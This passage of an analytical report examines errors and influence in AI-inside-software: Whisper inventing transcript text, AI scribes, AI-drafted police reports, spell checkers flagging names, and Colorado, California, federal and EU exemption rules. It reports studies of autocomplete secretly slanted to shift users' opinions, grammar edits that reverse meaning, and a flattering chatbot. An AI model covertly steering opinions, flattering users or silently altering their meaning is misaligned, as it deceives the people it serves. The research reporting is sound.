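The 1.4% is probably an undercount, because the researchers looked for text that differed between two runs on the same recording and would have missed an invention that appeared identically in both. An invention can appear in one run and not in the next, so a court that reruns a recording and gets a clean transcript cannot conclude that the original was clean. In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced inventions. Someone whose answers Whisper had garbled in April might have been unable to prove it by December unless the firm had kept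 the first transcript.

Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings through software from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. They found no comparable invented text and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The comparison favours the rivals because the researchers had picked those recordings for Whisper's failures on them.

Later tests suggest the problem is wider. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested four other recognisers on recordings without speech, and each wrote text for 25% to 36% of them. The paper's own system did so for 4.5%. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues found that Whisper-large-v3 produced text for 87% of their non-speech recordings, which they cut to 27% by adjusting the model's internal states. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts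 in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports 40% for the unmodified model on a different set of sounds. The percentages evidently depend a lot on which sounds the researchers choose, and none of them is the rate for ordinary conversation.

A supplier can truthfully advertise a low word error rate (WER) and still sell a recogniser with this fault, because WER divides errors by the number of words spoken and cannot be calculated when nobody speaks. An employer should therefore ask for a separate test on silence and background noise.

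A fault in one recogniser may also spread to others. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers have trained newer models, including Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts. This doesn't always pass on the fault in full, since *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites evidence that Distil-Whisper invents less text on long recordings than Whisper does. But a firm that avoids Whisper may still be using a model trained on its transcripts.

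### Routing a telephone call

Voice systems also decide where a call goes. The recogniser transcribes what the caller says, a classifier estimates what she wants, and the system sends her to a queue. Word error rate (WER) is a poor guide to how well this works. If a patient says "I can't make Tuesday" and the system writes "I can make Tuesday", only one word in four is wrong, but the hospital will expect her on Tuesday.

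The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to veterans, lists a "VA VoiceBot for Call Center Modernization" among its 215 high-impact uses of AI, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Federal agencies have to manage the risks of high-impact uses. The classification makes sense because a call that goes to the wrong queue can delay treatment. Veterans mainly arrange specialist appointments by telephone, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Medical Facilities’ Management of Specialty Care Calls* (2026).

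The VA lists the VoiceBot among its AI uses, but veterans may not be talking to it yet. MeriTalk reported that the VA had deployed only 138 of its 367 listed uses and had already retired 72. In April 2026 the VA was still asking suppliers for ideas on voice bots and on routing calls by the caller's intent, according to Washington Technology's *VA seeks industry ideas for contact center tech upgrade* (2026).

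The department says its use of AI improves veterans' access to care and helps staff work more efficiently. This is plausible for a system that answers calls when no human is free, but it is the department's own claim. There is better evidence of a benefit in hiring, where the experiment with 70,000 applicants found that an AI interviewer led to more job offers than a human one.

A caller may realise she is talking to a machine without knowing that it chose her queue. If it chose wrongly, she notices only a long wait or a missed appointment. To show what happened, an investigator would need the recording, the transcript, a record of how the system classified her request, and the queue it selected. A call log that shows only the queue would make the mistake look like an ordinary delay.

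### Notes from a medical appointment

An AI scribe records a conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the medical note. A recogniser predicts the transcript, and a language model then predicts a summary of it. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft before it enters the patient's record. Air Force Times reports the VA's claim that its Ambient AI Scribe reduces administrative work for clinicians.

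Errors may affect some patients more than others. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, tested four speech recognisers on conversations between nurses and patients at home, and all four were significantly less accurate for Black patients. The gap was largest in language about feelings and social matters, according to *Beyond Time Saved*, an article on AI scribes for nurses. The article criticises studies of scribes for mentioning such differences as a caveat without measuring them. Average time savings would not show whether Black patients' notes need more correction, or whether anybody corrects them.

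The VA treats its AI scribe as high-impact, so it has to test the tool before use and provide human oversight. But its clinicians can also paste clinical information into two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and ask for a note. The VA did not classify those tools as high-impact. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that VA leaders compared them to search engines and stressed the individual user's responsibility. The inspectors looked at 135 AI prompts that staff had shared with one another, and 79 of them were clinical.

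This seems the wrong way to divide scribes from general chat tools. A wrong dose in a note is equally dangerous whichever tool wrote it, and the chat tool has had less testing for writing notes.

The clinician who writes a note knows that AI helped, but later readers may not. The inspectors found that the VA had no way to identify AI-written notes afterwards, such as a label, and no specific way to report errors caused by AI. If a patient is harmed, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the doctor or the software introduced the mistake, and the VA cannot count how often the software does. The VA accepted the recommendations to evaluate the chat tools as high-impact and to monitor AI risks within its patient safety programmes. It agreed only in principle with a third recommendation, on how it uses and oversees the tools.

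A label alone would not show what the patient said. To show that, the clinic would have to keep the recording or transcript, which means storing very private conversations. Keeping it only until patients have had time to read their notes and object seems a reasonable compromise.

### Police reports from body cameras

Police officers can now have software draft their reports. The software processes the audio from an officer's body camera and writes a first draft, which the officer reviews and completes (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Supporters say this could save time. The best-known product is Axon's Draft One.

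Street recordings are difficult for any recogniser because they contain traffic, several people talking at once and long stretches without clear speech. The draft matters more than most transcripts because prosecutors may use the final report to decide on charges, and lawyers may question the officer about it in court, sometimes months later.

If the software or the police department discards the AI's first draft, nobody can tell which sentences the officer wrote and which the software wrote. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that the technology is designed to obscure this. Whether or not that is the intention, an officer caught in a false statement can blame the software, and a defence lawyer cannot check whether the software was responsible.

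California addressed the problem in Senate Bill 524 (SB 524), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 October 2025, as Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* reported. The law requires several things of a police department whose officers use AI for an official report:

- The report must name each AI program used and carry the words "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The California Legislature allows this notice either on each page or within the text.
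- The officer must sign to confirm having reviewed the report and that its facts are true.
- The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- It must also keep an audit trail that shows who used the AI and which footage went into it.

According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the first draft does not count as the officer's own statement. The law also restricts what suppliers may do with the information they receive from the police.

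Under SB 524, a notice shows every reader of the report that AI was involved, and the saved first draft shows what the AI wrote. The other voice systems leave both unclear. A defence lawyer who obtains the footage, the first draft and the signed report can see whether a false sentence came from the recording, the software or the officer.

But some of the evidence can still disappear. An April 2025 version of the bill would have made departments keep every draft (California Legislature, 2025). The final law requires them to keep only the first. If an officer generates a second draft and copies a paragraph from it, that paragraph would look like the officer's own writing when compared with the first draft. The officer's signature doesn't prevent this, because it confirms that the facts are true, not who wrote the text.

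## AI inside spell checkers and writing tools

People who type their answers avoid speech recognition errors, but software may still change their words. Spell checkers have done this for decades, and menus that once listed only corrections now also offer rewritten sentences and ready-made arguments.

### How a spell checker chooses a word

A classic spell checker assumes that the writer had a real word in mind and that typing may have garbled it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, explain the rule, which researchers at AT&T and IBM first applied to spelling around 1990. For a typed string *x*, the checker picks the word *w* with the largest value of:

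P(*x* | *w*) × P(*w*)

P(*w*) is how common the word is, and P(*x* | *w*) is the chance that somebody who means *w* will type *x*.

In the textbook's example, a writer has typed "acress". "Across" is a much more common word than "actress", but people leave out a "t" after a "c" more often than they type "e" for "o". These two effects nearly cancel out, and "across" scores slightly higher, at 2.8 to 2.7. But the writer meant "actress", since the full phrase was "stellar and versatile acress". If the checker also considers the neighbouring words, "actress" scores much higher.

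Now suppose that the applicant in the telephone interview has the rare surname Markel, and the recruiter types it correctly in an email. With invented but plausible figures, the checker compares two explanations:

| Intended word | How common it is | Chance of typing "Markel" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markel | 10⁻⁹ | 0.95 | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| market | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ |

The checker scores "market" about ten times higher than the applicant's surname, although the recruiter made no mistake. This is because P(*w*) reflects how often people in general use a word. In the applicant's own writing, her surname might be one word in a thousand, and it would then score 95,000 times higher than "market". She can add the name to the dictionary on her own computer, but that doesn't change the recruiter's computer.

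Jurafsky and Martin acknowledge that the basic method overcorrects rare words such as names. More careful checkers therefore change a word only if the correction is more probable by a set margin:

log P(*w* | *x*) − log P(*x* | *x*) > θ

If the developer sets θ so that a correction must be 100 times as likely as the typed word, the checker leaves the name Markel alone. But it also misses real errors, such as "two of thew" typed for "two of the", another of the textbook's examples, where the correction is only about 35 times as likely. A factor of 20 would get both cases right, but the checker would still change a surname ten times rarer than Markel. Whatever margin the developer sets, the wrong corrections mostly affect people with the rarest names.

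### Names marked as mistakes

Many checkers also underline any word missing from their dictionary. In 2024 a British campaign called "I Am Not a Typo" tested the names that were each given to at least three babies in England and Wales in 2021. Microsoft's English (UK) dictionary marked 5,492 of the 13,532 names as errors, or 41%, according to Creative Moment's *'I Am Not A Typo' calls for tech giants to correct autocorrect*. For babies born in Northern Ireland in 2022, the figure was 42%, and many of the names were Irish (The Irish Times' *Popular Irish names deemed typos by ‘harmful’ autocorrect filters* (2024)). A spokesman quoted in The Star's *'I Am Not A Typo'* (2024) said autocorrect changed the names of his colleagues Dhruti and Rashmi to "Dorito" and "Sashimi".

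The 41% is a share of distinct names, so a name given to three children counts as much as one given to thousands. Cambrian News reported that the dictionary marked only seven, including Seren and Alys, of the 100 most common Welsh girls' names. The share of children affected is therefore probably much lower than 41%, but the errors fall mostly on families whose names come from smaller or more recently arrived communities.

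Microsoft declined to comment in 2024. After a year-long campaign, it updated the dictionary using official statistics on names (Creative Moment's *I Am Not A Typo campaign prompts Microsoft to update English (UK)*). No law had required Microsoft to explain itself, so this is a small example of Johnson's point that outsiders can create accountability by demanding it. It helped that anyone could see the fault by typing a list of names and counting the red lines.

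### Genes that turned into dates

Spreadsheet programs make changes that are much harder to notice. If a biologist enters the gene symbol SEPT1, Microsoft Excel may store it as 1 September. Excel follows a fixed rule that treats text resembling a date as a date, which is simple automation rather than machine learning.

Ziemann and colleagues (2016) screened 35,175 spreadsheets that accompanied papers in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015 for *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) contained gene name errors. The more prestigious journals tended to have higher rates, perhaps because their papers come with larger datasets. A 2021 follow-up, *Gene name errors*, points out that the errors occur silently, can hide among thousands of rows and are difficult to audit.

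The errors continued despite the publicity. In a small sample from June 2022, *Gene Updater* found date errors in 28 of 81 files with gene symbols. The paper's repair tool corrected most of these files but could not always restore an entry such as "Mar-01". MARC1 and MARCH1 both turn into that date, so nobody can tell which gene the researcher entered unless the file describes it in some other way.

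The committee that names human genes eventually changed SEPT1 to SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 to MARCHF1. According to *HGNChelper*, the committee has announced that it has replaced every symbol that Excel turns into a date. Renaming the genes was apparently easier than getting the software changed, although LibreOffice, a free rival to Excel, did become less prone to making the conversion.

The gene errors show that the problem extends beyond AI. A fixed rule that silently changes data can do more damage than a neural network that underlines a word and leaves the decision to the writer.

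### From marking errors to rewriting sentences

For a long time, designers of writing tools limited suggestions to one to three words, because reading a longer suggestion could take more time than typing it. With language models, email programs and word processors now complete whole sentences, and one product may correct, rewrite and draft text. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), for example, lists first drafts, improvements to written communications and "AI-assisted tools in word processors" as separate uses of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

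A user who asks for a grammar check may therefore get other changes too. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each came with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision. The researchers gave the first drafts and the feedback to three language models, with instructions ranging from revising generally to correcting only the grammar. Even the grammar edits changed the meaning significantly. The models' edits moved the essays in the same direction, while the students' own revisions were smaller and more varied.

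One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready. The grammar edit reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed "perhaps". If a recruiter wrote that an applicant was "perhaps not ready" for a job and a tool removed "perhaps", the file would contain a firmer judgement than anyone had made.

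The experiment may overstate what an ordinary grammar check does, because the expert feedback also covered the essays' content and could have prompted the models to change it. The models were also among their developers' smaller ones, but a user cannot easily tell which model a menu item uses.

Changes like these affect how readers see the writer. In a study by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, 1,501 people in Britain wrote paragraphs on political questions. An AI model then wrote a version based on the writer's rating of the issue, their bullet points or their full paragraph, and the writer could edit it. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

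On scales from 0 to 100, AI assistance made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. It also made the odds that readers took them for native English speakers about four times as high. These distortions were smaller but persisted when the model had a full paragraph to improve. Writers did not want to seem more extreme, yet they edited only 23% of the AI texts and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

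An applicant who writes good but unidiomatic English may get a fairer hearing if a writing tool makes her letter read like a native speaker's. But *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) found, in an experiment with 118 people from India and the United States, that AI suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western styles of writing and saved them less effort than they saved the Americans.

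### Suggestions that change opinions

A tool that suggests how to finish a sentence can also influence what the writer thinks. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others got suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue that social media is either good or bad.

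People with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a matching effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effects on opinion were small, at 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations.

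Laziness explains only part of the result. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and the assistant's slant still affected those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences. Few participants noticed the slant, and even among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues used interviews with 19 writers and logs from 1,291 sessions. They found that people began judging AI suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas. Topics in the suggestions tended to appear in the essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt in control because they could edit everything.

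The 2023 experiment was weakened by not recording participants' opinions beforehand, which a later study by some of the same researchers corrected. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the later study's two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools, and those with slanted suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. This included the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less.

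In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions and, weeks later, wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the AI's position, while those of the control group did not. Neither experiment shows how long the effect lasts. Both used a deliberately slanted tool, so they measure what a biased tool could do rather than what today's products are doing.

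### Do warnings help?

Telling people about the bias did not reduce the shift in the second experiment, whether they got a warning before they wrote or an explanation afterwards. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Röttger and colleagues also tried pop-up notices, such as a warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The notices did not make writers edit more often or like the AI text less.

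Evidence on whether warnings reduce AI's influence is mixed. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss real personal conflicts with a flattering chatbot. A label describing the flattery made people trust the chatbot less but did not reliably reduce its influence. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people were warned that it had learned from sources on the other side of American politics. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* also found that a warning limited how far people picked up an AI system's mistakes when classifying images of tissue samples.

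Warnings may work better when people can see a separate claim to reject or an answer to check. An autocomplete suggestion becomes part of the writer's own sentence, which leaves less to reject or check. Warnings can also do harm. In the ChatGPT experiment, the chatbot's arguments supported the consensus among economists, and the warning made people more likely to keep a misconception.

Changing the model seems more promising than warning its users. Röttger and colleagues had a model produce several versions and picked the one they predicted would distort the writer's position least. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers preferred the AI text in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, so a company that made this change could lose customers to one that didn't.

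### Text that leaves the computer

A checker with a small dictionary can run entirely on the user's computer. Larger models usually run on a company's servers, so the user's text has to be sent there. The assistant that Jakesch and colleagues built sent a request whenever a writer paused for three-quarters of a second. Google's Chrome browser offers a choice between a basic spell check and an "enhanced" one, which sends what the user types to Google. In 2022 the security firm otto-js reported that the enhanced checkers in Chrome and Microsoft's Edge browser could transmit passwords if the user clicked a button to display them.

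Such a feature may send information about someone other than the person who turned it on. If a recruiter notes in an online form that an applicant has asked for time off for medical treatment, the spell checker could send this to a company that neither of them associates with the hiring process.

Writing tools can also get their users accused of cheating. American media reported in 2024 that a student at the University of North Georgia was on academic probation after detection software flagged her essay as AI-written. She said she had used Grammarly, a popular writing tool, only to correct spelling and punctuation.

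Both sides in such a dispute can be partly right. A detector looks for patterns typical of AI text, and a tool that rewrites sentences can add those patterns to an argument the student worked out alone. Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI edits gave the essays a combination of features that none of the human-written essays had. A university would therefore learn more by comparing the draft before and after the tool changed it than by asking "Did you use AI?"

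The writing assistant that Jakesch and colleagues built for their research recorded what each person typed, what the model suggested and what the person accepted. Similar logs from a commercial tool could clear an innocent student. But the company would control those logs, which would also contain every sentence she deleted. A version history that she keeps herself and can choose whether to show would protect her better.

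### Too minor to regulate?

There is a good case for not regulating writing tools. A misspelled name is usually a nuisance, the effects on opinion are small, and users can reject any suggestion. If every flagged spelling required a notice and an audit, people would soon ignore the notices, and small developers would struggle to pay for the audits. This is presumably why some laws exempt spell checking by name.

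The opposing argument is that small effects add up because so many people use the same tools. Naaman told Science News (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*) that to change an election result, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania." In the 2023 experiment, the favourable assistant raised agreement by ten percentage points. If a real product had a tenth of that effect on a million people who wrote about an issue, 10,000 of them would answer differently. For this to change an election result, the effect would have to last until they voted, which nobody has shown.

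Small effects also add up only if they point the same way, since random errors would mostly cancel out. When Röttger and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI, no two produced significant distortions in opposite directions, which supports the worry that the effects add up. Wrong corrections of names do not cancel out either, because they keep happening to the same people.

It seems sensible to base oversight on what a feature does. A feature that only marks words needs little oversight. Features that silently change text or supply its content should get more, especially when the text will help decide whether someone gets a job or a benefit. In those cases the organisation could keep the version from before the tool changed it, as California requires police to keep the first AI draft of a report. An exemption for "spell checking" makes sense for features that only mark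 words, but a developer can put features that change or supply text under the same menu item.

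## How laws and public inventories treat AI inside ordinary software

Several laws and rules exempt spell checking, but their wording differs so much that a feature can be exempt in California and regulated in Colorado. Whether an employer has to tell a rejected applicant that its office software affected how it judged her can depend on that wording.

### Why ordinary software gets an exemption

Colorado's 2026 law, Senate Bill 26-189, defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) very broadly, as any technology that processes personal data and computes a score, a ranking or "other information" that somebody uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. That definition covers a calculator when a recruiter uses it to add up an applicant's years of experience, and a database when the recruiter searches it to find her CV. The legislature therefore had to make exemptions. If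 every calculation required a notice, applicants would get one with every decision and could not tell which decisions involved a model that evaluated them.

*Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026), a comment to Colorado's attorney general from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), makes a similar argument about human review, which anyone who gets an adverse outcome may request. If a change of shift counted as an adverse outcome, employers would spend their reviewers' time on rotas and have less for people who had lost a job. CCIA's members sell this software, so they gain from narrow rules. Their argument is still sound for calculators and rotas, though it is weaker for a feature that scores people.

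### The condition that Colorado dropped

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which the 2026 law replaces, listed 18 technologies that did not count as high-risk AI, including firewalls, calculators, spell-checking and spreadsheets. Any of these lost its exemption if it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one, meaning its output assisted the decision and could alter the outcome.

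Under that wording, a recruiter could have spell-checked her own letters without taking on any legal duties. If she had rejected every application with more than three underlined words, the spell checker would have become a substantial factor in her decisions, and the employer would have had to tell the applicants. This notice would have mattered to applicants with unusual surnames, because many spell checkers underline such names.

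The 2026 law has a shorter list of 14 exempt technologies, which includes spell-checking without any condition. Because the exemption is part of the definition of ADMT, it doesn't matter under the law whether the spell checker influenced the decision. An employer that judged applicants by counting red underlines could argue that it had used no ADMT and owed them no notice. The applicants could still sue under discrimination law, which the act leaves intact, but they would first have to find out about the underlines some other way.

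The 2026 law also mostly exempts health-care organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. It still applies when they make employment decisions, and they must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. Insurers that follow Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law says the law does not apply to state and local governments, even though the law's list of covered fields includes "essential government services". The department encourages these governments to comply voluntarily.

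### One scorecard, two legal results

Spreadsheets are the only item on the 2026 list with a condition. They are exempt if they "require human analysis" and do not use machine learning, foundation models (large general-purpose models) or large language models.

Suppose the bank with the ten-point loan scorecard keeps it in a spreadsheet. If the bank's staff chose the points and somebody analyses each total, the spreadsheet is exempt. If a model built into the spreadsheet program learned the same points from past loans, the spreadsheet is not exempt, even though the applicant gets 5 points and is refused in both cases. If a consultant trained the model on another computer and the bank typed in the resulting points, it is unclear whether the spreadsheet is exempt, because the spreadsheet only adds up the points.

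The distinction makes some sense. When staff choose the points, someone at the bank can be asked why a postcode is worth two points, whereas a learned weight may only reproduce the bank's earlier choices. But the applicant needs to know about the scorecard either way, and she cannot tell from her refusal whether staff chose the points or software learned them.

The meaning of "use" is also unclear. Large spreadsheet programs now come with a language model that many users never open. If the condition refers to the program, hardly any modern spreadsheet is exempt, but a column of simple sums is still exempt if the condition refers to the particular file and what the bank does with it. The second reading seems more sensible, although it requires someone to check each file.

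CCIA points out that the other 13 technologies have no such condition, and it asks the attorney general to confirm that they remain exempt when they use machine learning. It wants the exemptions to depend on what a product does, not how it works. The request is reasonable for modern spam filters and virus scanners, since they rely on machine learning.

The same principle, that function is what counts, would limit the exemption for spell-checking, whether or not CCIA intends this. A checker that uses a language model to correct "acress" is still a spell checker, but a feature that gives an applicant's letter 6 out of 10 has a different function, even if the developer puts it in the same menu. Likewise, a database program that ranks borrowers does more than store and find records, so calling it a database should not exempt the ranking.

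### When does a score influence a decision?

A grammar score that is not "spell-checking" still has to pass a second test before Colorado's duties apply. It must "materially influence" a consequential decision. The 2026 law splits this into two parts, and both must hold:

- The output is more than a trivial factor in the decision.
- The output affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or by limiting the options.

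The 2024 act required only that an output be able to change the outcome. Under the new wording, an employer can admit that a score could have changed the outcome and still deny that it did.

CCIA finds even this too broad and suggests some signs that a score did not matter. One is that removing the score would leave the outcome unchanged "in the substantial majority of cases". This test works badly when only a few people are chosen. In the telephone interview example, 10 of 60 applicants get an interview. Suppose that without the wording score, two of those ten would have lost their places to two others. The outcome would still be unchanged for 56 of the 60 applicants, or 93%. The test would then suggest that the wording score did not matter, although two people missed an interview because of it.

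In general, if an employer selects a share *s* of the applicants, removing a tool can take a place away from at most a share *s* of them and give one to at most another *s*. The share of unchanged outcomes is therefore at least:

1 − 2*s*

If an employer interviews 5% of applicants, at least 90% of outcomes would stay the same even if the tool had replaced everyone on the interview list. The more selective the employer, the less this test can detect. It would be better to ask how many of the people selected would have kept their places. In the telephone interview, eight out of ten would have.

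CCIA offers the test as one sign among several, and its examples are more helpful. It accepts that a tool clearly has a material influence if it ranks job applicants and the employer interviews only those at the top. This description fits the telephone interview. Its example of no material influence is a tool that drafts an interview summary, which a manager then reviews afresh alongside her own notes.

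The attorney general's first draft of the rules, from August 2026, took a different approach. Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) describes a presumption that an output influenced the decision if three things were true:

1. It ranked, scored or classified the person, drew an inference about her, set a threshold or limited the options.
2. The decision-maker reviewed it, or it screened the information that the decision-maker saw.
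3. The decision was consistent with it.

An applicant ranked nineteenth whom the recruiter did not invite meets all three conditions. The employer could rebut the presumption, but it might need to have kept evidence that the recruiter used her own judgement or relied on other documented reasons. The burden of proof therefore falls on the employer, which has the information. Under New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, the employer can decide privately that the recruiter gave the rank too little weight for the law to apply.

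### The rules and the court case

The Colorado Department of Law received more than sixty comments on the August draft and published a revised draft on 6 October with a new framework for deciding when an output materially influences a decision. It held the public hearing on 26 October and, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), adopted the rules on 19 November.

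The adopted rules count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, so they can cover software that helps decide which borrowers get a repayment plan. A company has to grant human review only where this is commercially reasonable, but it must support any refusal with specific evidence. The relevant factors include the possible harm to the person, the cost and whether the company has qualified reviewers.

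Before the rules can take effect, the attorney general must issue a formal opinion on them and the state must publish them. They become final twenty days after publication, so publication by 12 December would make them final by 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect.

The act also faces a challenge in federal court from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, until about 17 December, to ask the court to block the act. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The firm notes that xAI may not make the request.

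The duties could therefore apply from January, before the only official who can enforce them is allowed to do so. In Bovens's terms, deployers would owe people an account, but the forum could not yet impose consequences on those that failed to give one.

### California's condition

The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) in July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to its *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)* (2025). Businesses that already use ADMT for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply with the ADMT-specific duties.

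California's list of ordinary software resembles Colorado's and includes spellchecking, calculators, databases and spreadsheets. These tools are exempt only if they do not replace human decision-making. An employer that automatically rejected applications in which a spellchecker underlined more than three words would therefore lose the exemption.

However, this condition adds little, because the Californian definition already covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses the output without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

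This requires more than a glance at a list. The recruiter in the telephone interview example sees only the rank and invites the first ten, so she probably does not count as involved, and California's rules would apply. If the employer trained her to read the scores, gave her the CVs and let her change the list, the rules would not apply, even if the scores still decided most cases. In Colorado, that employer would still have to tell the applicants about a score that affected the outcome. CCIA wants Colorado to move closer to California's threshold so that companies can follow similar rules in both states. That would simplify compliance, but many people harmed by a score would no longer receive a notice.

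### Federal purchases

The US federal government has a separate exemption for products it buys. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued rules for buying AI in its memo M-25-22, which excludes common commercial products with AI inside them, such as word processors. To decide whether a product is exempt, an agency considers whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI.

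The agency can easily apply the test because it can answer both questions from a sales brochure. But neither question covers how the agency will use the product. A word processor passes whether the agency uses its AI to correct a memo or to grade job applicants' essays. A specialist grading tool with the same model would fail because AI is its main purpose.

A companion memo, M-25-21, fills part of this gap with rules on use. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety, and it requires the agency to manage the risks. An agency can therefore buy the essay-grading word processor as ordinary software and still have duties when it uses the software to grade applicants. But by then the agency may have missed its best chance to demand test results and records from the supplier, which is during contract negotiations.

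### The EU AI Act and finished text

The EU's AI Act does not list exempt products. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system do say that standard spreadsheet software without AI features falls outside the act altogether. Software that counts as AI is then high-risk if its developer intends it for one of the listed uses, such as hiring, unless an exception in Article 6(3) applies. The exceptions cover a system that does one of the following without posing a significant risk of harm:

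- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It looks for patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a human properly reviews the result.
- It prepares material for an assessment.

According to Recital 53, an explanatory passage in the act, improving the language of an already drafted document, for example, falls under the second exception. Indexing, translation and "text and speech processing" can fall under the fourth. A tool that corrects a recruiter's rejection letter is therefore not high-risk, and a tool that transcribes interviews may not be either.

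The exceptions do not apply when a system profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. Scoring job applicants' grammar very probably counts as profiling. A developer that relies on an exception must also document its reasons before selling the system, so that an authority can ask to see them later, whereas Colorado's exemption for spell-checking creates no such record.

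In the telephone interview, the transcript goes straight to a tool that scores it. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the transcriber and the scoring tool would therefore probably count as parts of one high-risk system, even though a transcriber that only prepares text looks exempt by itself.

Article 50(2) requires developers of systems that generate text to mark the output so that other software can recognise it as artificial. They are exempt to the extent that the system provides "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning.

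This makes sense for an ordinary spell checker but will be hard to apply to newer tools. In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, even edits meant to correct only grammar changed the meaning. The developer can hardly predict which sentences a grammar command will change in this way, so it would have to mark all of the output or test how often the meaning changes.

### Four products under five texts

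The table applies these texts to four products. "Exempt" means only that the main duties in that text do not apply.

| | Spell checker in a word processor | Grammar score used to rank applicants | Meeting transcriber used in job interviews | Spreadsheet whose built-in model scores borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 act | Exempt unless it is a substantial factor in the decision | High-risk | High-risk if the decision relies on its text, unless it performs only a narrow procedural task | High-risk if the score is a substantial factor |
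| Colorado, 2026 act | Exempt | Covered if the score affects who is invited | Exempt if it only prepares text for a person to review | Covered if the score affects the loan |
| California | Exempt unless it replaces human decision-making | Covered only if nobody properly reviews the ranking | Exempt while people make the decision | Exempt unless it replaces human decision-making |
| M-25-22 (federal purchases) | Exempt | Exempt inside a common office product, covered as a specialist tool | Exempt inside general meeting software, covered if AI transcription is the main purpose | Exempt |
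| EU AI Act | Not high-risk | High-risk if the developer intends it for hiring | Probably not high-risk unless it also evaluates people | High-risk if the developer intends it for credit scoring |

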